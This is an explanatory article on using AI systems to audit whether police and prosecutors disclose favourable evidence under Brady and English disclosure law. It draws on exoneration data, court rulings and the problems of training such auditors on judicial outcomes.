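# AI systems as auditors of whether police and prosecutors follow the rules

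## What it means for an AI to audit officials

In American law, prosecutors' duty to share evidence with the defence goes back to the case of John Brady. In the late 1950s Brady and a companion, Boblit, took part in a robbery in Maryland that ended in the victim's death. The two men were tried separately, and each was convicted of first-degree murder and sentenced to death. Brady told the jury that he had taken part but Boblit had done the killing, and his lawyer asked the jurors only to spare his life. Before the trial, the lawyer had asked to see Boblit's out-of-court statements. Prosecutors showed him several but withheld one, dated July 9, 1958, in which Boblit admitted the killing. Brady learned of it only after an appeal court had upheld his conviction.

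In *Brady v. Maryland*, Justice Douglas (1963) wrote for the US Supreme Court that prosecutors violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal proceedings, when they withhold favourable evidence that the defence has requested and that is material to guilt or punishment, "irrespective of the good faith or bad faith of the prosecution". The Court upheld a Maryland decision that gave Brady a new trial on his punishment only, since nothing in Boblit's confession could have reduced Brady's crime below first-degree murder.

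To find the missing statement, someone had to compare the prosecution's file with what the defence had received. Courts, researchers and police departments have begun to give part of that kind of work to AI systems, which can search more case files and transcribe more recordings than any team of people could. These systems check the conduct of police officers and prosecutors, whereas "AI oversight" usually means people checking AI systems.

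### The four parts of an audit

An audit needs a rule that binds an official, a record of what the official did, a comparison of the record with the rule, and a consequence if the two do not match. In Brady's case, the rule was due process, and the record was the full set of Boblit's statements, alongside the ones Brady's lawyer had seen. The comparison came too late to affect the first trial or the first appeal, and the consequence was a new trial on punishment.

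An AI auditor takes over the job of comparing the record with the rule, or makes a first pass at it. Legislatures and courts still write the rule, officials still produce the record, and a judge or a superior still has to act on what the auditor finds. The auditor's work is easier because the disclosure rule, as Douglas stated it, applies whether the prosecutor acted in good or bad faith. Case files can show whether a statement went to the defence, but they seldom show what the prosecutor intended.

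People who audit an AI system go through the same steps. The developer's policy or a regulation is the rule, the system's outputs and logs are the record, human reviewers compare them, and the developer can retrain or withdraw the system. Auditing officials is quite different in practice, because a developer can run an AI system again on the same input, but nobody can rerun a street stop or a murder investigation. Officials also write much of the record that auditors read, so an officer who never files a report of a stop leaves no paperwork to check. And officials have lawyers, unions and rights of appeal, so a false accusation from an auditor harms someone who can and will contest it.

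### What the law requires

Later decisions turned Douglas's sentence into a three-part test, whose standard statement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1999 decision in *Strickler v. Greene*. The evidence must be favourable to the accused. The state must have suppressed it, whether wilfully or by accident. The accused must also have suffered prejudice, which in practice means that the evidence was material. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that the outcome would have been different had the defence had it.

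Favourable evidence includes exculpatory evidence, which points towards innocence or a lesser offence, and impeachment evidence, which gives reason to doubt a witness. Louisiana, for example, did not disclose impeachment evidence in the murder trial of Juan Smith. An eyewitness identified Smith at trial, but had said shortly after the murders that he could not identify any of the perpetrators. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Justice Thomas dissented in *Smith v. Cain* (2012) because he saw no reasonable probability that the undisclosed statement would have persuaded the jury. An auditor can find such a statement by searching the file, but deciding whether it was material is a legal judgment on which Supreme Court justices can disagree.

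England and Wales put the duty into statute after a series of miscarriages of justice in which prosecutors had failed to disclose what they held. Section 3 of the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires the prosecutor to give the accused any undisclosed material that "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining" the prosecution's case or of assisting the defence, or to state in writing that there is none. A court can order material withheld in the public interest. The prosecutor applies the disclosure test before trial, and its threshold is lower than that of the American test, under which a court usually asks after a conviction whether the item had a reasonable probability of changing the result.

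Most of the difficulty lies in what English lawyers call unused material, the relevant items that investigators keep but the prosecution does not expect to rely on. According to the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), a disclosure officer must examine this material, list all of it on schedules, draw the prosecutor's attention to anything that may meet the disclosure test, and certify having done so. The defence ordinarily receives the schedule of non-sensitive items but not the schedule of sensitive ones. An auditor can compare the certified schedules with the material itself and look for items that the schedules omit or describe misleadingly.

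### Why anyone proposes a machine

The main argument for using software is the volume of documents. The Serious Fraud Office prosecutes the UK's largest fraud and bribery cases. *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (Fisher, 2025), an independent review for the government, reports that the largest case on the office's system had 48 million documents, or 6.5 terabytes. Fisher thought it inconceivable that officers could accurately review and schedule that much by hand. Reading each document for one minute would take 800,000 hours, well over 400 years of full-time work.

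The anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption's *Collapse of major bribery prosecution triggers review of disclosure* (2026) cites a separate review of the criminal courts that dates the 48 million figure to January 2025 and gives an average of about six million documents per case in 2017. The first figure is a maximum and the second an average, so they don't show eightfold growth. Even the average fraud case has more than four million documents, according to the Home Office's July 2026 press release, *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. Using software doesn't guarantee a complete search. The Serious Fraud Office dropped a decade-old bribery case in February 2026 after discovering that its old search software had missed items.

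Police recordings pile up in the same way. During a year-long trial of body-worn cameras in London, 814 officers made 48,281 recordings totaling 12,212 hours, and officers reported that prosecutors often could not view the footage. The Metropolitan Police then announced plans to buy about 20,000 cameras. If each camera went to one officer who recorded at the same rate, the force would collect about 300,000 hours a year. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI in policing that includes these trial figures, also reports that forces review footage in response to complaints and incidents rather than by systematic sampling.

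 What such a system leaves out is every encounter that nobody complained about.

American departments are in a similar position. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, says in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* that police, communities and prosecutors can review very little of the footage, "often under 5%". This is an expert's estimate, not a count, and its source has an interest in the technology. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, supports White's research and has also funded Truleo, the company whose automated review tool White is testing. The Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two*, a briefing on the same technology, similarly reports that supervisors who audit footage at random often review only a limited number of videos a month.

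Governments have adopted AI mostly to save time and less to audit officials. The Home Office press release cites an estimate that officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure work and case files for cases that prosecutors later judged to need no further action. In the UK's *Government response to Part One of the Independent Review*, which replies to Fisher in detail, ministers agreed to amend the disclosure code so that officers and prosecutors may use technology to find and review material without reading every item by hand. They described the technology as an aid to professional judgment, not a substitute for it. Using such a tool to prepare disclosure is part of an officer's job, whereas an audit is a second look at whether the officer did that job properly. The same software could be used for both, which is one reason it matters who runs it.

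### Who runs the audit

A prosecutor's own office has the widest access to the file. Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Suppression*, report that American prosecutors regularly use technology-assisted review, software that learns from a reviewer's labels which documents to show next. An office could run it again to look for Brady material, the evidence it must disclose under *Brady*. Its incentive is mixed, because courts have not settled whether prosecutors are liable for favourable evidence in their files that no one on the team knows about. If ignorance is an excuse, an office that searches hard takes on obligations it could have avoided by searching less. Hartline and colleagues argue for liability regardless of knowledge, which would remove the advantage of not looking.

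Police supervisors know the officers and can correct them the next day, but they are judging their own people, which can make their reviews too lenient. In New York, a federal court ruled in 2013 that the city's stop-and-frisk practices were unconstitutional and appointed an independent monitor to oversee reform. In the first half of 2025, reviewing sergeants and lieutenants found 99% of stops compliant, while the police department's own audit section and the monitor's team both found substantial non-compliance. The Queens Eagle's *NYPD units continued unconstitutional stops in 2025, federal monitor finds* reports that, starting in March 2023, the audit section failed to audit stops by a citywide response team, and that the department began to fix this only in March 2026.

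AI does not fix this by itself if the same people hold the recordings. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo by law scholars at Vanderbilt and New York University, warns that the tool may never reach its potential while police keep sole control of the data, and calls for the law to treat footage as "civic data" that belongs to the public.

The defence has the strongest motive to find what the prosecution missed, but usually the poorest access to the material. Some American jurisdictions have open-file discovery, in which prosecutors hand over most of what they hold, and defence lawyers there can run the same kind of search software. Fisher considered a similar model for England and Wales, known as giving the defence "the keys to the warehouse", but rejected it because it would require a change in the philosophy of justice, new data protection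 law and a lot of money. Fisher did recommend that defence firms receive licensed access to the document tools that investigators buy. These tools would help the defence much less than access to the file, because lawyers cannot use them to search documents they have not received.

A conviction review unit is a team, usually inside a prosecutor's office, that re-examines old convictions. It can often read the whole prosecution file, and its members can be people who did not work on the original trial. But it answers to an office whose past work it may have to find was wrong.

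An outside body has the least reason to protect anyone, but it depends on somebody with authority to open the records. New York's monitor has a court's backing. The NYPD Monitor's *Compliance Snapshot of NYPD's Stop, Frisk, and Search Practices* (2026) covers whether stops are lawful and whether supervisors and the department's audit section are catching the improper ones. In April 2026 the NYPD Monitor (2026) filed with the court an AI study of body-camera recordings from 2022 to 2024. The study, *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2026), used language in the recordings to tell stops, in which police detain a person, from encounters that the person is free to leave.

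### How good is the search?

An audit can be measured by its recall, the share of relevant items it finds, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. An auditor that flags everything has 100% recall but very low precision, and people still have to read the whole file.

The New York study, for example, used a model to look for stops that officers had failed to document as stops. *AI for Research*, the team's summary of its methods, reports that human reviewers checked the 300 recordings the model ranked as most likely to be misdocumented and found that 36.3% of them, or about 109, were undocumented stops. Precision was therefore 36.3%, nearly double the 18.7% rate under the monitor's usual random sampling. Those 300 recordings contained half of all the undocumented stops that the monitor's team eventually identified, so recall was about 50%, for a quarter of the reviewing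 effort.

The researchers could calculate recall only because people had also reviewed the recordings that the model ranked lower. Nobody will do that for 48 million documents. This is an example of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. People who rely on an AI auditor's findings have to judge its work from the small part of the record that they can read.

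## Deciding what to check: the evidence from exonerations

Nobody can check every rule in every case, so whoever sets up an audit has to decide which breaches to look for first. Known wrongful convictions are an obvious guide. The National Registry of Exonerations, a project of three American universities, lists every known exoneration in the United States since 1989. *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (Gross, Possley, Roll and colleagues, 2021) examined the first 2,400 and found that official misconduct had contributed to 54% of the convictions. The most common kind by far, concealing evidence that favoured the accused, occurred in 44% of the 2,400 cases.

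### How the Registry counts misconduct

A case enters the Registry when an official body, after re-examining the evidence, either declares a convicted person innocent or lifts every consequence of the conviction. If the body only lifts the consequences, new evidence of innocence must have been part of the reason. The Registry's researchers do not judge innocence themselves, and officials can disagree about it. In Louisiana, Elvis Brooks spent 42 years in prison before a prosecutor admitted failing to turn over key fingerprint evidence and the conviction was overturned. Webster (2026) reports in *He's Eligible for Up to $480,000 After Being Wrongly Imprisoned* that the state's attorney general still maintains that Brooks is guilty, and has opposed all but one of 23 compensation claims from people with vacated convictions.

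*Declaration of Jessica Weinstock-Paredes* (Weinstock Paredes, 2023) explains the coding to a Florida court and attaches the full study. A researcher gathers public material, such as court filings, news reports and interviews with lawyers, then writes a summary and codes hundreds of variables. A research scholar reviews the coding and discusses any disagreements with the first researcher. Two faculty editors review it again, and an editor resolves any remaining disputes. Research assistants, mostly law students, did most of the coding for the misconduct study.

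The Registry counts misconduct only if an official violated a duty and the violation helped to convict the person. This excludes a good deal of rule-breaking. In Glen Nickerson's case, police threatened to charge alibi witnesses as accomplices and have the state take their children, but the threat does not count because the witnesses testified anyway. An officer's lie in a search-warrant application does not count either, since it plays no part in the trial. An auditor of police conduct would want to flag both. The Registry is stricter than the courts about hidden evidence. Gross and colleagues counted it whether or not it was material, partly because they doubted that anyone could apply the materiality test consistently.

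### What officials did

The Registry publishes a similar breakdown each year. The 2024 figures below come from the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The 2025 figures come from the next report, which Levy (2026) quotes in *National Registry*, a post on a forensic evidence blog. A case can appear in several rows.

| | First 2,400 exonerations | 147 exonerations in 2024 | 97 exonerations in 2025 |
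|---|---|---|---|
| Any official misconduct | 1,296 (54%) | 104 (71%) | 70 (72%) |
| Favourable evidence not disclosed | 1,064 (44%) | 95 (65%) | 55 (57%) |
| Witness tampering | 409 (17%) | 43 (29%) | 42 (43%) |
| Perjury by an official | about 13% | 39 (27%) | 30 (31%) |
| Misconduct in interrogations | 165 (7%) | 9 (6%) | 11 (11%) |

The higher rate of misconduct among recent exonerations does not mean that officials are behaving worse. People exonerated in 2024 had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison, so the figures mostly describe investigations from a decade or more ago. The mix of cases has also changed. Homicides made up 58% of exonerations in 2024 but only 40% of the first 2,400, and murder cases have the highest rate of known misconduct. The first 2,400 also include 149 people in Harris County, Texas, who pleaded guilty to drug possession, though what they had turned out not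 to be illegal drugs. Only four of those cases involved known misconduct, and excluding the group raises the overall rate from 54% to 57%.

The Registry also expects to find more exonerations for 2025 than the 97 it had found by April 6, 2026. It has already raised its count for 2024 from 147 to 158, according to Levy's companion post, *National Registry of Exonerations* (2026).

Police committed misconduct in 35% of the first 2,400 cases and prosecutors in 30%. Gross and colleagues used more detailed coding of the first 1,361 cases to see who hid evidence. Officials had hidden evidence in 520 of these, not counting cases where they hid only their own misconduct. Prosecutors were responsible in 73% of the 520 and police in 33%, with some overlap. The researchers held the police responsible only where, as far as anyone knew, the prosecutors were unaware of the evidence. An AI that reads only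 the prosecutor's file could therefore miss hidden evidence in as many as a third of these cases.

Eric Robinson's case is one example. Los Angeles police arrested him for a drive-by shooting in 1993 and excluded him as a suspect within days. Months before the trial, a sergeant learned who the real shooter was. The police told neither the defence nor the prosecution, and a court convicted Robinson of murder. His lawyers discovered all this only after they obtained the complete police file, and he was exonerated in 2006.

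Most of the hidden evidence concerned the prosecution's witnesses. Officials hid impeachment evidence in 416 of the 520 cases (80%), direct evidence of innocence in 325 (63%), and both in half. In the full set of 2,400, they hid impeachment evidence in 805 of the 1,064 concealment cases (76%). Officials hid a witness's reason to lie, such as a deal on the witness's own charges, in 21% of the 1,361 exonerations, and an earlier statement that contradicted the witness's testimony in 14%.

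This kind of evidence is harder to search for than a laboratory result, because it matters only if the witness testifies. At Quedillis Walker's murder trial in California, an acquaintance named Sarah Dunbar testified that Walker had threatened her with a knife and a gun. Twelve years later she admitted she had lied in return for a deal on drug charges. A note of that deal in the file for Dunbar's drug case would look routine to anyone who didn't know she was a witness against Walker. An auditor therefore needs a list of the witnesses and may need files from other cases.

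### Which breaches leave a trace

Under the Registry's definition, an officer who plants drugs and keeps quiet about it has concealed evidence. Of the 1,361 cases with detailed coding, 660 involved some form of concealment, and in 140 of those, about a fifth, officials hid only their own misconduct. A search of the files might find nothing in such a case, because the concealment need not involve a document.

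For an auditor, the important thing about a breach is the trace it leaves in the records. The table below sorts several kinds of misconduct by trace, using cases that Gross and colleagues describe.

| Trace | Misconduct | Example | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in one record | Hidden laboratory result | John Thompson, Louisiana: a test showed that blood left by a robber was not Thompson's | Laboratory reports and a list of what the defence received |
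| Visible in one record | Hidden lead to another suspect | Michael Morton, Texas: neighbours told police about a man who parked a green van and walked into the woods behind Morton's house | Police interview notes and a list of what the defence received |
| Visible by comparing records | False police report | Wassillie Gregory, Alaska: an officer wrote that Gregory had clawed at him, but video showed the officer slamming Gregory onto the pavement | The report and the video |
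| Visible by comparing records | Hidden contradictory statement | James Haley, Massachusetts: two witnesses testified that they had seen Haley near the scene around the time of a murder, after telling police that they had not seen him for over a month | Police interviews and the trial transcript |
| Visible by comparing records | Hidden history of a witness | Alvena Jennette and Daryl Austin, New York: the sole eyewitness had played the same part in several of the same detective's earlier murder cases | Files from all the detective's cases |
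| Absent from every record | Threat to a witness | Ricky Jackson, Ohio: police told a 12-year-old that they would arrest his parents if he withdrew his story | The witness's own account |
| Absent from every record | Planted drugs | George Almond, Illinois: a police sergeant claimed that 20 bags of heroin belonged to Almond | Complaints and arrests across many cases, which might show a pattern |

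An auditor who reads the hidden laboratory result can see that it is important, and then only has to check whether the defence received it. But Gregory's police report would look ordinary to anyone who had not seen the video.

Requiring police to keep a record can make misconduct easier to detect. In Arizona, the only evidence connecting Debra Milke to the murder of her son was a confession that Detective Armando Saldate said she had made. Nobody else heard it, and Saldate did not record the interrogation, although his supervisor had told him to. An AI could not have established what Milke said, but it could have flagged the missing recording. It could also have searched court rulings from Saldate's other cases. In four of them, judges had thrown out confessions or indictments because he lied under oath.

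Planting drugs can leave evidence in the same way. Ronald Watts, the sergeant who arrested Almond, repeatedly framed people, and other officers had reported him to their superiors years before the FBI arrested him. The file of any one arrest would contain little more than the word of several police officers against that of an accused drug dealer. An auditor who could read the complaints and arrest reports together would have had a much better chance of detecting the framing.

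### Following one case through the records

Peter Rose's wrongful conviction in California involved all three kinds of trace. The victim, a 13-year-old girl, looked at a set of photographs after the rape and did not identify Rose. Police officers accused her of lying and of being a prostitute, and bullied her until she identified him. They hid the bullying and the failed identification. The prosecution hid a test of semen from the crime, which showed that the rapist's blood type was different from Rose's.

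The blood test would have been the easiest to find. Before the trial, an AI with the prosecution's file could have searched it for forensic results that excluded the accused and checked whether they were on the list of material sent to the defence. A conviction review unit could have run the same search years later. Defence lawyers searching only their own papers could at best have noticed a reference to a semen sample without a matching result.

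If an officer noted how the girl responded to the photographs, an AI with the police file could have found the failed identification and compared it with her later one, again before the trial. Otherwise, only the girl and the officers knew about it, and the AI could not have found it in the file.

A search could have found the bullying only if somebody had recorded it. But when a witness fails to recognise a suspect and then identifies him after more time with the police, there is good reason to ask what happened in between. An AI could flag that sequence, though a person would have to ask the witness about it.

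It also matters who would have received the AI's report. The prosecutors already had the blood test, so a report sent only to them would have given them no new information. The same report sent to a judge or to Rose's lawyer could have cleared him before the trial began.

### What exonerations leave out

The 54% can't be used as an estimate of how often officials break the rules. Estimating that rate would require detailed information on a representative sample of all convictions, and Gross and colleagues point out that no such data exist. At least 95% of American convictions come from guilty pleas, which usually leave little or no record of how the case was built. The researchers also think that most innocent people who are convicted are never exonerated.

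The Registry can count only misconduct that someone discovered. Suppose officials hide a document in 100 cases and threaten a witness in another 100, and investigators eventually uncover half of the hidden documents but only 5% of the threats. The data would show 50 hidden documents and five threats, although the two breaches were equally common.

In 2010, Kathleen Ridolfi and Maurice Possley of the Northern California Innocence Project published a study of California court decisions that had found misconduct by prosecutors. Improper closing arguments appeared in these decisions about seven times as often as concealed evidence. Among exonerations, by contrast, prosecutors conceal evidence about ten times as often as they make improper arguments. Most of the California decisions were first appeals, in which judges read the trial record, which includes closing arguments but not hidden documents.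 Exonerations typically follow long reinvestigations, which can turn up papers that the trial court never saw.

Exoneration rates are far higher for the most serious crimes. Compared with robbery, the rate is about 9 times as high for rape, 37 times as high for murder without a death sentence and 210 times as high for death sentences. This is partly because police and prosecutors push harder on weak murder cases, which leads to more mistakes and misconduct, and partly because lawyers, journalists and courts examine serious cases more closely after conviction. Non-violent crimes account for more than 80% of felony convictions in state courts but only 19% of felony exonerations.

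John Thompson's case shows how much the discovery of an error can depend on the severity of the sentence. Prosecutors in New Orleans convicted Thompson of an armed carjacking and used that conviction to help obtain a death sentence for a separate murder. Fourteen years later, 30 days before the execution date, an investigator found the blood test that cleared Thompson of the carjacking. Gross and colleagues conclude that nobody would ever have found the test if Thompson had faced only the 49-year sentence for the carjacking.

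Exonerations are also more likely to expose breaches that leave a paper trail. Only 13% of the 520 cases with hidden evidence involved a physical object, such as a weapon or clothing. Officials may have more documents than objects to hide, but objects are also easier to get rid of for good, while reports tend to exist in several copies. Sandra Hemme spent more than 43 years in prison in Missouri for a murder she did not commit. When her lawyers asked for DNA testing, they learned that virtually all the physical evidence had been destroyed. According to the Innocence Project's *Annual Report 2025*, the lawyers' investigation instead found withheld evidence about another man's crimes in the months before and after the murder.

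Police frame-ups in drug cases are badly under-represented for a different reason. By 2018 the Registry knew of 17 groups of cases, with more than 2,500 exonerations in total, in which corrupt officers had framed people, mostly by planting drugs. It had too little information to list most of these people individually, and the study of 2,400 exonerations includes only 66 of them, all from the Watts scandal in Chicago. If the other cases had been included, fabricated evidence would rank much higher among the kinds of misconduct.

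A case coded as free of misconduct may still have involved some. The study coded the cases of Jean Dorval and Duquene Pierre, who were wrongly convicted of a New Jersey murder, as free of misconduct. In June 2020, a third man convicted with them was exonerated, and the Registry learned that officials had hidden evidence and tampered with witnesses in all three men's cases. Anyone who trains an AI on these labels should therefore take "no misconduct" to mean that no misconduct is known.

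Exonerations are a sensible guide to what an AI should look for first. Undisclosed evidence has helped to convict many innocent people, and much of it is in files that software can read. But an office that checks only for undisclosed documents, and finds none, has learned very little about whether its detectives threaten witnesses. If it reviews only cases that resemble past exonerations, it will also spend most of its time on murder cases.

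Harris County shows what routine checking can find. Its crime laboratory tests seized material even after a defendant has pleaded guilty, which few other laboratories do. For years the results had little effect, because the paperwork often went missing or prosecutors ignored it. In 2014 the district attorney's conviction review unit took over and began to clear the backlog. The study of 2,400 exonerations includes 89 for misdemeanors, the minor offences that make up at least 80% of American convictions. Drug cases from Harris County account for 58 of the 89.

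## Turning a disclosure rule into a question a machine can answer

An AI cannot find Brady violations just by searching a file, because whether a document points to a violation depends on what the defence received, how the defence could have used the document, and what else the jury heard. Whoever sets up the auditor has to turn each element of the rule into its own question. Software can check whether a document was disclosed by comparing a list of the documents in the file with a list of those sent to the defence. But to decide whether an undisclosed document was material, the auditor has to judge whether there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result of the trial.

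An invented case shows the difference. Someone robs a pharmacy, and the police charge a regular customer named Moss after a passer-by, Hale, picks Moss out of a set of photographs. Two weeks later a detective writes in a notebook: "Hale rang. Less sure of the face, he had a hood up. Asked if we could help with her taxi licence." At trial, Hale testifies that she saw Moss's face clearly. The defence has never seen the note, and the jury convicts.

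### Did the defence receive it?

The auditor needs an inventory of what the police and prosecutors hold and a list of what the defence received. Anything that appears only on the inventory is a possible disclosure failure. In Moss's case, the police log lists pages 40 to 44 of the notebook, but the defence signed only for pages 40 to 43, and the note is on page 44. The software has to compare contents as well as titles, because a receipt that said only "detective's notebook" would hide the missing page.

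The inventory has to cover police records too. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), prosecutors have a duty to learn of favourable evidence known to the police and to anyone else acting for the government in the case. *The Brady Materiality Standard* (Garrett and Gershowitz, 2026), a study of how courts apply the rule, cites a collection of 386 successful Brady claims. In 51% of them, the evidence never reached the prosecutor handling the case.

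A gap between the lists is not always suppression in law. In *Big Data and Brady Disclosures* (2024), Chen explains that some federal courts excuse prosecutors if the defence could have obtained the item with reasonable effort. One defendant, Stokes, said that jail phone records would prove that an ex-girlfriend had made up a call. Prosecutors refused to supply the records, and the appeal court found no violation because Stokes could have subpoenaed them.

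Comparing lists can also miss suppression. In a cocaine case, prosecutors told the defence about tapes that described an informant's role but falsely claimed that the tapes would be of no value to the defendant, and the court treated that as suppression. An auditor should therefore report only that the defence does not seem to have received an item, and let a lawyer decide whether it was suppressed.

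### Is it favourable?

Whether the detective's note helps Moss depends on Moss's defence. Suppose Moss admits taking the money but says the pharmacist handed it over to repay a debt. Then nobody disputes who was at the counter, and Hale's doubts about the face hardly matter. Her request for help with the licence matters only if she testifies. In *Kyles*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that whether an item is favourable often depends on the other evidence in the case, so prosecutors would have to use judgment even under a rule that required them to disclose everything favourable.

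Before trial, an auditor working for the prosecution may not know what the defence will argue. One way round this is to give the AI the list of witnesses, a summary of what each is expected to say, and several common defences: the police have the wrong person, a witness is lying or mistaken, no crime took place, or the accused played a smaller part than alleged. The AI then flags any document that would help at least one of these defences. With each defence added, the AI finds more useful documents but also raises more false flags.

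Some of the most useful comparisons are between two versions of a witness's story. Chen describes a drug case in which a cooperating witness testified to telling the defendant that "the drugs were in the car". In earlier meetings with prosecutors, the witness had said "the merchandise was in my car". An appeal court held that the earlier version was favourable because the defence could have argued that the witness embellished the story to please the government. A search for the word "drugs" would miss the earlier statement, but a language model that compares both accounts is more likely to notice the change.

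Courts can make this question easier to answer by listing what evidence must be disclosed. After scandals at state drug laboratories, the highest court in Massachusetts asked a committee to draft a Brady checklist that would clarify the meaning of exculpatory evidence. An auditor could check every document in the file against each item on such a list.

Several federal appeals courts limit the disclosure duty to "patent" evidence, which helps the accused on its face, and exclude "latent" evidence, which helps only in combination with other information. In one case, the prosecution of Harris rested on a shooting victim's identification. Tests later showed the bullets matched those fired in a restaurant robbery three weeks after the shooting, and another suspect had confessed to that robbery. Prosecutors did not disclose the confession. The court rejected Harris's claim because the confession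 was to a different crime and did not bear directly on his guilt.

An AI with access to both files could be very good at finding such links. A conviction review unit would want to know about them, but the AI should report them under a separate heading, because a prosecutor who failed to disclose one may not have broken the rule as these courts read it.

### Is it material?

The test here is a reasonable probability of a different result, which the U.S. Supreme Court defined in *United States v. Bagley* (1985) as a probability "sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome". No one has assigned that probability a number. In *Kyles*, the Court added that the accused need not show that an acquittal was more likely than not, or that too little evidence would have remained to convict.

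*Kyles* also requires courts to judge the effect of all the undisclosed items together, so software that scores documents one at a time can't apply the test. Three minor contradictions in three witnesses' statements might each look harmless but together ruin the prosecution's case.

Suppose the other evidence against Moss was a fingerprint on the pharmacy counter and a video of a man in a similar jacket. A judge who started with the note would ask how a defence lawyer would have used it, and would probably find it material. Hale would have had to explain the hood and the taxi licence in front of the jury. Without a confident eyewitness, the fingerprint proves very little because Moss was a regular customer, and plenty of people own that jacket. A judge who started by listing the identification, the fingerprint and the jacket could instead call the case strong and conclude that one page of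 a notebook would have changed nothing.

If the police had found the pharmacy's cash drawer in Moss's car, the same note probably would not be material, even though the detective and the prosecutor would have behaved the same way. Materiality depends on whether the evidence might have changed the verdict, so it is a poor measure of whether officials did their job.

Garrett and Gershowitz call reasoning "guilt-based" if it starts from the trial evidence and ignores the undisclosed item, and "evidence-based" if it works out the item's effect on the whole case. The law requires evidence-based reasoning. A judge using it still considers how strong the other evidence was, but only after working out how the missing item would have affected that evidence.

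### How courts have applied the test

The rulings in the study come from a database of state and federal cases from 2015 to 2019, which Garrett, Gershowitz and Teitcher built in *The Brady Database* (2024). The public version, the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *The Brady Database* at Duke University, holds more than 1,300 cases. The researchers started with 1,340 cases and removed those that did not discuss *Brady* or did not concern a failure to disclose favourable evidence, which left 808.

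Courts found a violation in 81 of the 808, or 10%. In another 110, they accepted that the prosecution had failed to disclose favourable evidence in time but ruled that the evidence was not material. Garrett and Gershowitz dropped seven of these because the defence had received the evidence late but could still use it at trial. They read the remaining 103 rulings and coded the type of evidence and the judges' reasoning.

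In 103 cases, courts agreed that the defence had been denied favourable evidence but found no violation. The undisclosed evidence was useful only for impeachment in 79 of these (77%), compared with 39 of the 81 violations (48%). Across both groups, claims based only on impeachment evidence succeeded in 39 of 118 cases (33%), and claims based only on exculpatory evidence succeeded in 28 of 41 (68%). These rates are approximate because the database counts some cases with several pieces of evidence more than once.

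The table shows what the evidence was. Percentages are out of 123 items for the "not material" rulings and 93 items for the violations.

| Undisclosed evidence | Favourable but not material | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by witnesses | 24 (20%) | 18 (19%) |
| Rewards or deals for witnesses | 20 (16%) | 15 (16%) |
| Other reasons to distrust a witness | 18 (15%) | 16 (17%) |
| Witnesses' convictions or investigations | 16 (13%) | 2 (2%) |
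| Problems with police | 16 (13%) | 16 (17%) |
| Forensic evidence | 10 (8%) | 12 (13%) |
| Physical evidence | 9 (7%) | 5 (5%) |
| Confessions | 2 (2%) | 2 (2%) |
| Miscellaneous | 8 (7%) | 7 (8%) |

The article's introduction mentions more than 20 secret plea agreements among the "not material" rulings, but its detailed count lists only 20 deals or benefits of any kind. Only eight of those involved a possible plea deal, and in five the police had paid a witness. The police category is also broad, including an officer under investigation for theft, a sheriff who lied about his credentials, and several undisclosed police reports favourable to the defence.

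Apart from witnesses' criminal records, the two columns are very similar. Knowing that the prosecution hid a witness's statement, for example, barely helps predict whether the court found a violation. The court's decision must depend mostly on the details of the item, the rest of the trial and the judge's reasoning.

Judges used only evidence-based reasoning in 55 of the 103 rulings and mixed it with guilt-based reasoning in 38. Seven relied on apparent guilt alone, which is 7%, though the introduction says "nearly 10%". Four gave practically no reasons. (One ruling counts twice because the court treated two items differently.)

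One of the seven cases is a double murder in Pennsylvania. No fingerprints, fibres or hairs connected the defendant, Hill, to the killings, and the main evidence was a confession from Hill, who had a cognitive impairment. Police files held neighbours' statements that contradicted the prosecution's account of when one victim died, and documents that supported Hill's earlier claim that someone else had committed the other murder. The court called this evidence "clearly exculpatory", but when it decided whether the evidence was material, it discussed none of it and pointed to the confession.

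Garrett and Gershowitz thought the great majority of these rulings were reasonable, though they had only the courts' own accounts and not the trial transcripts. In a Wisconsin case, for instance, prosecutors had not disclosed a witness's pending charges, but the jury already knew about the witness's 20 convictions. The study's sample is not random, because it includes only rulings that the researchers could find in a legal database, and state courts often do not publish decisions on old convictions.

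### What an AI would learn from court rulings

Court rulings are tempting as training data for an AI auditor because there are thousands of them, they are public, and each ends in a decision that a developer can code as yes or no. The developer could train a model to predict those decisions, or use them to grade a model trained another way.

Either way, the auditor would learn the courts' habits. The type of document barely predicts the result, so a model would rely on other clues, and an obvious one is how judges describe the evidence of guilt. In 21 of the 103 rulings, they used words such as "overwhelming" or "compelling". A model trained to match these outcomes could learn that undisclosed evidence is harmless whenever the accused looks guilty. It could also learn to discount impeachment evidence, which made up most of what officials hid in the exoneration cases.

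Such an auditor would be least reliable in the cases that matter most. Anyone wrongly convicted at trial looked guilty to the jury or judge, sometimes because of what the prosecution had left out. In *Kyles*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that the state's case looked much stronger, and the defence case much weaker, than if the jury had known all the facts. Garrett's earlier research on people later cleared by DNA tests found that judges had often dismissed trial errors as harmless, citing powerful or even overwhelming evidence of guilt.

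Scoring an auditor against court rulings would hide the problem, because an auditor that repeated the court's mistake in Hill's case would gain a point and one that flagged the neighbours' statements would lose one. Suppose an auditor correctly flagged the evidence in all 184 cases where courts either found a violation or ruled that the evidence was favourable but not material. Courts found violations in only 81 of those cases, so the auditor's precision, measured against their final decisions, would be 44%.

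"No violation" is also a mixed label. It covers frivolous claims, evidence that the defence already had, and at least 103 cases, about one in seven of the failed claims, in which the prosecution withheld something favourable to the defence. It even covers dishonesty. In *United States v. Garcia*, a federal prosecutor encouraged a witness to help with a state investigation and said that the government would take this into consideration, but later told the court that the witness had been offered nothing for it. The court found no violation because the jury already knew that the witness had a plea deal and expected a lighter sentence. A useful audit of prosecutors' conduct would still flag this case.

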